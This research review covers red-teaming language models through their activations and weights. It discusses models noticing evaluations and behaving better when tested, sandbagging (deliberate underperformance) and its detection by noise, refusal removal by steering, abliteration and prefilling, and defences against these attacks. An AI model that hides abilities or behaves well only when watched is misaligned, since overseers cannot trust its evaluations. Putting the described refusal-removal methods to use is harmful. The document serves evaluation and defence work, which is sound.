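Anthropic has reported that its later models are increasingly aware of being evaluated. In its summary of tests on Claude Sonnet 5, the company writes that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes significant rates of this awareness, which the models did not always express. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

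*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that internal readouts connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released in November 2026. The rate was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

These figures aren't comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which was a share of turns rather than transcripts. If awareness appeared independently in 7.6% of turns, 55% of ten-turn transcripts would contain it at least once. The newer measure is also stricter in one way, because it counts only awareness that a judge could link to something the model did.

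cheema's main complaint is that the card for Mythos 5.2 offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in size or even in direction. It is a fair complaint. A model that behaves well in 43% of its tests because it has noticed the test is much more worrying than one that notices and then makes some harmless choice, such as giving a more thorough answer. The steering experiment on Mythos Preview at least tried to measure the difference.

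Some outside evidence suggests that the effect may be more than modest in the newest models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line in the prompt identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The study was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would be hard to dismiss if it held up on other tasks.

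This experiment needed no access to the model's internals, so a tester can use prompts alone to find out whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. Prompts are less useful for removing that belief, because telling the model that the situation is real might not convince it and might even make it more suspicious. Extra prompt testing is unlikely to match an internal intervention for this purpose.

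The steering experiments on evaluation awareness involved little automated search, because the researchers decided beforehand to suppress that awareness. For Mythos Preview, a program generated the pairs of prompts, but the auditors chose the three concepts, and the steering strength depended on how far the activations could be changed before the model's outputs broke down. The work on Sonnet 4.5 came somewhat closer because it used SAE features, but these were already linked to evaluations. The experiments support changing activations as a way of auditing models, but they do not show that a program could have discovered on its own that awareness of tests was affecting the results.

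### Adding noise to find deliberate underperformance

A model might also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly on tests for it, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could then release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) describes a way to check for sandbagging that needs no hypothesis about how the model represents tests or harm. The researchers add small random changes to the model's weights and rerun a benchmark.

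Adding random noise to a model normally makes it perform worse. But a model that is deliberately underperforming has to work out the answer and then avoid giving it. If the noise disrupts the avoidance more than the working out, the model's score goes up. An unusually large improvement after adding noise is therefore a sign that the model was deliberately underperforming.

The researchers tried this on models they had instructed to underperform. A full sweep used up to 100 nonzero noise levels with five random draws at each, or about 500 benchmark runs. Five draws were enough to consistently improve the underperforming models' scores. A single draw usually produced a larger improvement than any seen in the same model without the instruction to underperform. The success rate for single draws ranged from 61% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to 100% for a version of Mistral 7B. At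 61%, the chance that all five draws miss is less than 1% if the draws are independent.

Noise also restored much of the lost performance in password-locked models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a certain password. It never helped when the prompt contained the password, as one would expect if noise works by disrupting the underperformance.

No single amount of noise worked for every model and benchmark, so a tester has to try many. This makes the procedure a kind of automated search, with the advantage that the score to maximise is accuracy on a test with known answers. A search for hidden misconduct has no equivalent score, because an intervention that makes the model misbehave more might be causing the misconduct instead of uncovering it. Noise is much less likely to make a model answer difficult questions correctly by accident.

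The method changes weights rather than activations, and the models in the experiment underperformed because somebody had told or trained them to. A model that had learned to underperform for its own reasons might do it less crudely, for example by making mistakes that are hard to distinguish from honest ones. Transcript reviews are also weakest in this case. Anthropic had a model grade 800 transcripts from Mythos 5.1's biology and cybersecurity tests for sandbagging, and none scored above 1 out of 10. Such a review can catch a model that writes about holding back or fails in a strange way, but a wrong answer with plausible working would look the same whether or not the model knew the right one.

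## How can a real weakness be told from damage done by the intervention?

When an intervention makes a model misbehave, it may have caused the problem rather than exposed an existing weakness. Other explanations also need to be ruled out, such as a judge misclassifying broken text or a vector scoring highest out of a thousand by chance.

### States that no prompt can produce

The main objection to internal red-teaming is that an intervention can push activations where no input would put them, so the resulting behavior may not be something the model would do without it. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) formalized this objection as a theorem.

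Prompts are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, so in principle one could list them all, along with the activations they produce. Let F(s) be the activation for prompt s at some layer and token. Adding a vector v gives an activation that another prompt s′ could produce only if

F(s) + v = F(s′)

so v has to equal one of the differences F(s′) − F(s). These differences also form a list, and a vector drawn at random from a continuous space has zero probability of being on it. Mishra and colleagues prove the same for difference-in-means vectors, for almost any choice of model weights. They also show that if somebody picks v to force a match at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next.

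The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it concerns only exact matches. It would hold even for an added vector of length 0.000000001, which would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A tester needs to know how far the steered activation is from the nearest natural one, and whether the model behaves similarly with both. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness for later work.

The researchers measured some distances between steered activations and those produced by text, in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. They searched the vocabulary, token by token, for text whose activations matched the steered ones. Every search failed at the first token. The closest text was usually the original prompt, which produced the ordinary unsteered answer. They also showed a model up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. With 32 or more examples,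 the model often stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones.

So the prompt and the vector seem to work by different mechanisms. But an attacker wants the harmful answer, whichever activations produce it, and here a prompt was enough to get it. Mishra and colleagues overstate their result when they write that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour, because their theorem covers only internal states.

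A comparison of two versions of Llama-3-8B, the standard one and one with extra training against perturbed activations, better supports their caution. A simple text attack that controls how the answer begins succeeded on 93% of harmful requests against the standard version and on none against the version with extra training. Steering succeeded on 99% and 91%, respectively, so someone who ran only the steering test would have rated the two models about equally weak.

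### Replies to the objection

Planted behaviours give the clearest evidence that an intervention can expose a real weakness. Mack and Turner's search for hidden backdoors did not target any particular output, yet several vectors made the model repeat the exact message its trainers had planted. A damaged model would not write that message by chance, and the vectors could not have supplied it, because nothing in the search referred to it. A vector may therefore bring out behaviour that some prompt can also trigger, even if no prompt can reproduce the vector itself.

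A result reveals less about the model when the searcher put more information into the intervention. The gradient-based searches for refusal directions were aimed at the opening of a particular harmful answer, and a vector with thousands of adjustable numbers can encode part of that text. A random vector isn't fitted to any answer, so it doesn't carry such information.

The type of failure matters too. If adding a random vector to a model's activations makes it give accurate instructions for something dangerous, the knowledge was already in the weights. Deception and power-seeking have no similar check, because a model needs no special knowledge to lie, and a large enough vector could create the tendency itself.

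Finally, as Mishra and colleagues accept, the objection does not apply to someone who has the model's weights. That person still needs a usable answer, so the errors described below also matter for open-weight models.

### Judges that count broken text as harmful

In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how often judges make this mistake. They ranked SAE features by how closely each aligned with the refusal direction, then switched off the top features while the model wrote its answer. An answer counted as a success only if the filter model Llama Guard rated it unsafe and an automatic check, based on measures such as length, repetition and word variety, found it coherent.

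With 1,600 features turned off, Gemma 2 9B gave coherent harmful answers to 22% of requests. With 3,200 off, that rate fell to 9%, and only 31% of its answers were coherent. One person then read a sample of the answers that Llama Guard had rated unsafe. All 30 incoherent answers were broken text. Of 30 coherent answers from the 1,600-feature setting, 25 were harmful. So about one in six was a false alarm even after the coherence check, although with such a small sample the true share could be from about 7% to 34%.

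A coherence check cannot catch fluent text that does not fulfill the request. Luo and colleagues therefore added a second judge, a HarmBench classifier that checks whether the answer carries out the harmful request.

| Model | Intervention | Llama Guard | HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal direction, all layers | 42.3% | 36.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,600 features off | 47.7% | 0.8% |
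| Gemma 2 9B | 1,600 features off | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,600 features off | 35.5% | 34.7% |

On the smallest model, a search scored by Llama Guard alone would have ranked the features above the refusal direction, but the second judge classed nearly all of the features' successes as false. The second judge's instructions did not quite fit the prompts in that test. However, the Llama test drew its prompts from the same source, and the two judges' rates were close there.

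Judges can report similar success rates and still disagree about which answers succeeded. On Llama, their agreement on individual answers had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. At those success rates, that means they disagreed on roughly 28% of the answers. This is a problem for a search because it learns from individual verdicts.

### The luckiest of a thousand vectors

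Suppose a program tests 1,000 vectors on 100 requests each, which gives 100,000 answers. The judge flags 4.6% of them, or 4,600, and 94% of its flags are correct. (Korznikov and colleagues reported similar figures.) About 276 of the flags are wrong.

If the 276 false successes were spread evenly, there would be about one for every four vectors, which would hardly matter. But a judge's mistakes may cluster on a few vectors, because a given vector tends to push the model into a given style. If five vectors accounted for 200 of the 276, each would have 40 false successes out of 100, and all five would outrank the best feature that Korznikov and colleagues found, which succeeded on 35 requests. A judge's precision on a random sample of flags is therefore a poor guide to its precision for the top-ranked vectors.

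Luck has a similar effect even if the judge is perfect. If every vector had the same true success rate of 4.6%, the best of 1,000 would typically succeed on 12 or 13 requests out of 100. On 100 new requests, it would average 4.6 successes and reach 12 only about 0.2% of the time. Retesting the top 20 vectors this way takes 2,000 answers, a fiftieth of the number used in the original search.

Real vectors differ in how often they succeed. If all 1,000 features had been equally effective, about 991 of them would have succeeded at least once, but only 817 did. Luck alone also couldn't explain a feature with 35 successes. Still, that feature's success rate on new requests is probably below 35%, because the top-ranked feature tends to be lucky as well as effective.

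The same problem affects the choice of strength and layer, since each extra setting tried is another chance to succeed by luck. Testing on new requests can also show that a vector's average effect is misleading. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis covering 36 behaviours, Braun (2025) reports that effects vary from one prompt to the next, and earlier studies found that on some prompts the effect is the opposite of what was intended. Vectors were more reliable when the differences between the paired activations used to build them pointed in similar directions, which a tester can check before steering.

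### Side effects that look like precision

Switching off chosen features seems more precise than steering with a whole vector. Luo and colleagues tested this by comparing interventions that changed Gemma 2 9B's activations by the same total amount. Switching off features at layer 20 produced 7 to 10 percentage points more coherent harmful answers than steering against the refusal direction at every layer.

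However, this comparison applied one intervention at a single layer and spread the other thinly over the whole model. When Luo and colleagues steered with the refusal direction only at layer 20, the ranking reversed.

| Size of the change, relative to the activation | Features off | Refusal direction, same layer | Part of the refusal direction within the features' span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 13.5% | 17.0% | 14.2% |
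| 0.20 | 16.3% | 22.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.31 | 20.9% | 49.6% | 41.4% |

Plain steering confined to the features' directions did at least as well as switching the features off (last column), so those directions were not the limitation.

Luo and colleagues ran the fairer comparison only on this model. On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, switching off features worked far better than all-layer steering, but the same flaw might explain the gap. On Llama, all-layer steering succeeded on at most 5.7% of requests. Luo and colleagues attribute this to how Llama represents refusal, but a weak baseline seems at least as likely an explanation, since Wang and colleagues controlled the same model's safety refusals with a single dimension.

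Switching off 1,600 random features in Gemma 2 9B produced harmful answers to only 1.5% of requests, so general damage alone does not explain the effect of the chosen features. But switching off the random features did cut the model's score in school mathematics from 70% to 38%. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell by only a point, so a tester who used only that test would have missed the damage. In Gemma 2 2B, switching off the chosen features left the mathematics score 44 to 50 points lower than steering of the same size did.

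An intervention can also do fairly little damage when it pushes a behavior one way and a lot when it pushes the other way. When Luo and colleagues amplified the refusal features to make the 9B model refuse more, its mathematics score fell as low as 4%. Adding the refusal direction instead left the score at about 68%.

Random controls can be unfair too. In Gemma 2 27B, switching off 1,600 random features changed the activations by 2% of their size, compared with 27.5% for the chosen features. A change that small would probably have had little effect whichever features were switched off. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane, used a control that was only partly random. It defined the plane by the refusal direction and a random direction. Steering refusals then worked less well in most models but still worked well in Qwen2.5-7B. Because the plane still contained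 the refusal direction, the Qwen result is not evidence that random directions control refusal.

A side effect can be a real weakness, though. Li and colleagues found that steering Qwen 14B towards "self-awareness" raised the attack success rate from 4% to 42%. Since such effects correlated with the steering direction's overlap with the refusal direction, the steering probably weakened refusal fairly specifically rather than damaging the model in general.

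### Labels and simple baselines

Tan and colleagues' test of agents showed that a feature's label, which describes the text that activates it, is a poor guide to how the feature steers. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scored features in two Gemma 2 models on both activation and steering. Most features did well on one measure, but only a few did well on both.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, researchers gave a Qwen model 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a medical hazard. The model missed 79 of the hazards, although a simple classifier could identify them almost perfectly from its activations. The activity of 3,695 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features was linked to hazards, yet clamping the top 20 corrected none of the model's mistakes. This doesn't necessarily mean the labels were wrong. Clamping random features had no effect either, and the researchers had trained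 the SAE on only those 400 messages, so the intervention may have been too weak.

The same study tested a second model, which has built-in labelled medical concepts. The best setting for the hazard concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but caused the model to miss 25 of the 47 it had detected. Doing the same to random concepts corrected 26 and caused 29 new misses. Without the random control, the 17 corrections might have looked like a modest success.

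Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared steering methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (a), following the instruction (b) and being fluent (c). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while gibberish that mentions the concept gets nothing. Wu and colleagues chose each method's strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

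| Method | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Retraining a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen for detecting the concept | 0.157 |

Stronger steering always made the models worse at following instructions. Choosing features that detected the concept well did not help. Wu and colleagues attributed part of the SAEs' poor result to shallow automatic labels.

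Later work has partly vindicated SAEs. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* selected features by their effect on the output. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, these features scored highest on the same benchmark among methods that change activations. At another layer, they reached 91% of the best score. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering.

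In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe feature steering as "an exercise in controlled damage". They labelled features by matching them to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts. With the best matches, steering scored close to LoRA but below prompting. The comparison with LoRA is somewhat generous to steering, because they took the LoRA score from the original benchmark. Prompting improved with their simpler labels, and LoRA might have too.

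AxBench gives red-teamers a reason to run simple methods alongside any feature search, although it tests how well a method can introduce a topic, not how well it finds safeguard failures. If a difference-in-means vector or an ordinary prompt causes the same failure, the search has found nothing new. A search that finds no failure may have used poor features, so its result doesn't show that the model is robust.

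### Behaviour that returns

When clamping a feature stops a behaviour, the behaviour may still not depend on that feature. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, researchers often restored the behaviour with the clamp still on.

In the refusal experiment, the clamp made a model refuse 24 prompts that it normally answered. After the researchers added a second change to the activations, the model stopped refusing 23 of them, but only 15 of the answers resembled the originals. On another set of prompts, it stopped refusing all 43 but gave the original answer to only 19. A tester who counted only missing refusals would have put recovery at 96% and 100%, although only 63% and 44% of the answers had come back.

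Researchers clamped features in a model to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology. A second change, found by search, restored 90 of 91 correct multiple-choice answers without measurably moving the clamped features. However, the search aimed directly at the correct letter, so it may have pushed the model towards that letter without restoring any knowledge. A good check would be to search equally hard for a change that produces a wrong letter. If that worked as often, the 90 restored answers would be weak evidence that the model had regained the knowledge.

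The behaviour returned only when the researchers computed a new change for each prompt. Their results show that a feature can control a behaviour without being the only way to produce it, but not that clamps wear off in ordinary use.

### Models that correct themselves

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, describe how a model can recover from steering without a second intervention. They asked models to explain everyday topics while steering them with an unrelated SAE feature. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain probability while they amplified a feature for body positions. The model began by discussing standing and sitting, said it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant explanation while the steering was still on.

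Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved in about half of those, or 3.8% of all its steered answers. Four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. None of the models restarted in any of the 7,892 unsteered answers.

The model may be reacting to its own off-topic text rather than detecting the steering itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave it the off-topic opening of a steered answer and turned the steering off, it restarted more often (7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% under steering) and nearly always improved. The text alone is therefore enough to prompt a restart. However, having relevant text to continue from accounts for only about half of the improvement after a correction. Steered answers scored 8.7 for relevance when the model started from nothing, 30.4 when it continued from an on-topic passage, and 54.5 when it continued from an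 equally long correction of its own.

Self-correction can lead a tester to overcount or undercount successful attacks. A judge that reads only the start of an answer may count a success that the model later takes back. The 32-token answers in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, for example, leave little room for a restart. But a judge that treats every restart as a recovery may miss a success, because the new answer may be no better. When McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to help. They did not steer the model towards harmful content, so it is unknown how often a model would take back a harmful answer.

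### A testing procedure

A tester who has a promising intervention can check it in five steps, starting with the cheapest.

1. **Retest it on new requests.** Fix the vector, layer and strength first, and use requests that played no part in the search. A hundred requests are enough to expose most lucky vectors. For a vector with a true success rate of 35%, they give a standard error of about 5 points.

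2. **Compare it with random vectors of equal strength.** Add them at the same layer and tokens, and check that they change the activations by the same amount. With 99 random vectors, a candidate that is no better than random has only a 1% chance of beating them all. The tester should also subtract the candidate vector. General damage is likely to appear with either sign, whereas a vector that specifically weakens refusals will often strengthen them when subtracted.

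3. **Check fluency and general ability.** The tests should include a task with several steps, such as school mathematics, as well as factual questions. Answers need to be long enough for the model to fall apart or correct itself. If ability drops sharply, the tester can lower the strength and see whether the harmful answers outlast the damage.

4. **Use two judges, one of which the search never used.** One should rate whether the answer is harmful and the other whether it does what the request asked. A person should then read a sample of the successes from each of the top vectors, because a sample from the whole search would contain too few of them.

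5. **Try to cause the same failure with ordinary text.** The tester can run existing prompt attacks on the requests that the intervention unlocked, or search for text that moves the activations in the same direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues did with a refusal direction. The text has to produce the harmful answer, but it does not have to reproduce the steered activations. If the attempt succeeds, users of a hosted model could exploit the weakness too. If it fails, the risk to a hosted model remains uncertain. For an open-weight model, the tester can skip this step.

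## Can models be trained to withstand internal attacks?

When a search finds a change to the activations that stops a model from refusing, the developer can train the model to resist it. The developer applies the change, gives the model a harmful request, and adjusts the weights until the model refuses anyway. Training on one fixed vector would probably teach the model to resist that vector and little else, so most methods keep searching for new changes as training updates the weights. Researchers have proposed dozens of these and related defences. In a large 2026 benchmark, every defended model failed against at least one form of tampering.

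### Putting the search inside the training loop

Latent adversarial training alternates between attacking the model and repairing it. Let f be the layers below some point in the model and g the layers above, so that the output for a request x is g(f(x)). Let y be the answer the developer wants, and L a loss that is large when the model gives y a low probability. The objective is

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

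where θ stands for the weights and δᵢ is a change to the activations on example i. The inner step keeps the weights fixed and moves δᵢ in whatever direction raises the loss, shrinking it back to length ε whenever it grows longer. The outer step keeps δᵢ fixed and adjusts the weights so that the model gives the wanted answer despite the change. The finished model runs without any δ.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) wanted to protect models against failures that nobody had foreseen, rather than against an attacker with access to the activations. They reasoned that such failures would be easier to trigger through the activations than through the input. To test this, they planted backdoors in several models, then trained the models on clean data while perturbing either a hidden layer or the input.

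In an image classifier, perturbing the hidden layer brought a 68% larger improvement than perturbing the input, on a combined measure of ordinary accuracy and resistance to new attacks. In a text classifier, the advantage was only about 1%. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the hidden-layer method removed backdoors better on one dataset and worse on another, and some runs of both methods strengthened the backdoors.

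In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) targeted the inner step at a particular harmful answer ỹᵢ. The step searches for the change δᵢ that makes this answer likely, by minimising L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ). They perturbed the activations of the prompt tokens at four evenly spaced layers, and combined this with refusal training and perturbations to the input vectors.

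Prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, succeeded 49% of the time against Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusal training alone cut this to 14%, and the combination cut it to 7%. The combination also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 64% to 61%. It took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, whereas an older method that searches for adversarial text during training took over 6,000 times as much.

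The same idea helped with two other problems. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, did little to remove planted backdoors when the researchers did not know the trigger. Adding latent attacks to the training removed the backdoor in all five models they tested. Using latent attacks during unlearning also made the unlearned knowledge somewhat harder to recover. Retraining on two examples, up to 20 times, regained 75% of the score lost to unlearning when the model had been trained without latent attacks, and 60% when it had been trained with them.

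These experiments tested the finished models with prompts, triggers and retraining, but not with changes to the activations. Later tests that did change the activations were less encouraging. When other researchers removed the refusal direction from the Llama model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, the attack succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 53% for the original model. Mishra and colleagues also found that a hardened Llama model resisted a text attack but not a steering vector. One likely reason is that removing a direction at every layer can change the activations by more than ε, or at layers that the training never perturbed.

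### Training with the refusal direction removed

A developer who expects attackers to remove the refusal direction can train the model to refuse without it. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this called ReFAT, which removes the direction from the model's activations on some of the harmful training requests. Every four steps, ReFAT recomputes the direction by subtracting the average activations on 32 harmless requests from those on 32 harmful ones. This subtraction replaces the gradient search used in latent adversarial training, so ReFAT increases the number of forward runs by only about half and needs no extra gradient calculations.

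The researchers expected this to help against prompts as well. Four kinds of jailbreak had moved the models' activations against the refusal direction. When they reset the activations along that direction to their usual level for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working.

In tests, ReFAT lowered the attack success rate after removal of the refusal direction from 53% to 10% in Llama 3 8B, from 86% to 21% in Mistral 7B, and from 93% to 19% in Gemma 7B. Several prompt attacks also became less effective. Some still worked, often by leading the model to answer in another language or in slang, which was unlike the instructions used to compute the refusal direction.

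The researchers also argue that removing this direction approximates the worst possible change to the activations. Their evidence is that, at some layers, the refusal direction did more harm than nearly all of 99 random vectors. This is weak evidence, because a vector found by gradient descent could do much more harm than any of the 99.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) add a small search to the same idea in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. At each training step, their method computes a refusal direction for every layer, finds the layer where removing the direction makes harmful text most likely, and trains the model to resist that removal. They call this abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), after "abliteration", a common name for permanently removing the refusal direction from a model's weights.

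In Gemma 3 1B, ART cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model then refused 11% of harmless instructions, up from zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the rate from 99% to 65%. Retraining on harmful data still succeeded about 77% of the time, as often as before.

### Spreading or hiding the signal

Standard refusals are short and alike, which makes their shared direction easy to extract. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) describes training models on longer refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a brief ethical reason. After abliteration, three small models still refused between 91% and 97% of harmful requests, though the coherence of Llama-2 7B's answers fell from 100% to 89%. The refusal rates are impressive for such a simple change, but they were measured against the attack that the defence was designed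 to stop.

Other methods hide the activations that cause refusal. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) replaces them with random stand-ins and edits later components to respond to the stand-ins as they would to the originals. After abliteration, the refusal rate of the defended Llama-3-8B was only 2 points higher than that of the undefended model. The difference was 15 points for Gemma-2-9B, but the edit did more harm to that model's general ability.

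*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) adds a strong decoy signal that responds to harmful requests but is perpendicular to the refusal direction. An attacker who compares average activations then removes the decoy and leaves the refusals in place. This defence takes much less compute than retraining, but the attacker can notice that the model still refuses, compute the averages again and remove the next direction. The paper acknowledges that such repeated attempts remain a challenge for every defence it evaluated.

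A more ambitious approach is to make the averages uninformative. In Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, the training reduces

d = (m₁ − m₀)² / (v₁ + v₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average components of harmful and harmless activations along the difference-in-means direction, and v₁ and v₀ are their variances. If the averages are 6 and 2 and both variances are 1, then d = 8 and the two groups barely overlap. If training brings the averages to 4 and 3, d falls to 0.5 and the groups mix. Other terms in the loss keep the model's original refusals and helpful answers likely, so the model has to base its refusals on something other than this direction. The program recomputes the direction on every batch and selects the prompts that are easiest to separate.

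### Disrupting harmful content

Representation rerouting targets the model's ability to produce a harmful answer rather than its refusal. It trains the model so that its activations on harmful material no longer resemble the original model's. Ideally, the model then cannot continue a harmful answer coherently even if an attacker gets it to start one.

In Che and colleagues' work on unlearned knowledge, this method resisted prompts well but tampering poorly. For refusals, Brugere and colleagues cite earlier research in which rerouting still worked after an attacker removed a single direction, but failed when the attacker grouped harmful activations into clusters and removed several directions.

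In their own tests, rerouting with its published settings gave Qwen2.5-7B no protection from abliteration. When they trained 100 versions with different settings, the best one scored higher than any other rival to INSEP. A poor benchmark result may therefore mean only that nobody tuned the defence for that model.

### Making a model hard to retrain

Some defences prepare a model for attackers who change its weights. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) uses meta-learning, which means training a model with an eye to how it will respond to further training. At each step, the program simulates a short run of harmful retraining, measures how much the retrained copy prefers harmful answers to refusals, and adjusts the original weights to reduce that preference:

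min over θ of the average, over simulated attacks, of L(attack(θ))

A second part of the loss preserves ordinary behaviour. SEAM, a related method, trains the model until the gradient for learning harmful answers points against the gradient for ordinary competence, so that retraining the model to give harmful answers should also make it less competent.

Kuo and colleagues showed that attackers can bypass both defences without retraining the model. After abliteration, the undefended Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 85% of requests, the SEAM version to 73% and the TAR version to 26%. But TAR had also made the model less capable, lowering its MMLU score from 68% to 47%. In a second experiment with the same model and benchmark, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time. Adding ART reduced this to 67%.

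Retraining attacks also remain effective against the defences designed for them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released with defences, including TAR, ReFAT, representation rerouting and latent adversarial training. For each model and attack, an optimiser tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful while lowering its general ability by no more than 10%. *TamperBench* scored harmfulness from 0 to 1.

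Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. TAR lowered the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, but the defended model's accuracy on a harder version of MMLU was 18% before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. The most damaging attack was usually retraining on harmful data disguised as a jailbreak. The one attack on internal representations was fairly mild for models with seven or eight billion parameters, so the benchmark mainly shows that the defences fail against retraining.

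The defences did better when the attack was weaker. When the attack used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, a tuned version of a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but it made little difference against full-strength retraining. Such a defence could help a developer whose customers retrain a model on mostly harmless data, or stop an attacker who gives up early.

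### Why an old direction makes a weak test

A defence can pass a test against a known direction while leaving the model just as vulnerable to a new one. Suppose a model's activation is (3, 0) for harmful requests and (0, 0) for harmless ones, and the model refuses when the two numbers add up to more than 1. The refusal direction is (1, 0), and removing it from the activation stops the refusals.

The developer now trains the model to refuse without that direction, and the harmful activation becomes (3, 3). Removing (1, 0) leaves (0, 3), which still adds up to 3, so the model refuses and the repair seems to have worked. But an attacker who computes the averages again finds a new direction, towards (3, 3). Removing it leaves (0, 0), and the model complies.

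Training against freshly computed directions, as ReFAT and ART do, prevents this mistake but does not prepare the model for an attacker who uses a different layer, strength or method. Kuo and colleagues' results for SEAM show how much the choice of settings matters. An abliteration attack succeeded on 4% of requests with one randomly chosen setting, and on 58% with one setting chosen because it had worked on other requests. Trying all 96 settings on each request raised the rate to 73%. The 73% may overstate the attack's success, because 96 attempts per request leave more room for luck or a judge's mistake. The 58% avoids this problem because it comes from a single setting.

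Brugere and colleagues report that earlier work had tested each abliteration defence against at most one abliteration attack. They tested seven defences against five attacks on eight models, retraining every defence themselves. The table shows harm scores for Qwen2.5-7B under three of the attacks, where lower is better. The overall score, where higher is better, combines average harm across all five attacks with answer quality, acceptance of harmless requests and general knowledge.

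| Defence | Refusal direction removed | Removal tuned by an optimiser | Prefilling | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

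A developer who tested ART only with the standard removal would have seen harm fall from 0.80 to 0.16, but the automated search raised it to 0.60. Latent adversarial training almost completely stopped prefilling but gave no protection against the tuned attack. Refusal aliases seem to stop every attack, but only about half of that model's answers were coherent. Low harm can also come from refusing too much. On Llama-3.2-1B, latent adversarial training reduced harm to 0.003, but the model refused 86% of harmless requests.

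INSEP had the best average overall score on all eight models by a large margin, but some of that lead may come from the design of the test. INSEP trains against prefilling, one of the five attacks, and none of the competing methods does. The attackers' prompts also largely overlapped with INSEP's training prompts.

More importantly, Brugere and colleagues did not test the defended model against a gradient search. Comparing averages is only one way to find a refusal direction, and a gradient search does not need the averages to differ. Ordinary models have been found to contain cones of refusal directions, so INSEP may have blurred one direction while leaving others usable. The benchmark also left out random vectors and SAE features, which can weaken refusals without opposing the refusal direction. A varied search would include all of these attacks on the defended model.

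### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

The defences described so far are mostly meant to hold back knowledge that is still in the weights. A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, the text a model first learns from. An attacker who stopped the filtered model from refusing would have to supply the missing facts by retraining the model on them or putting them in the prompt.

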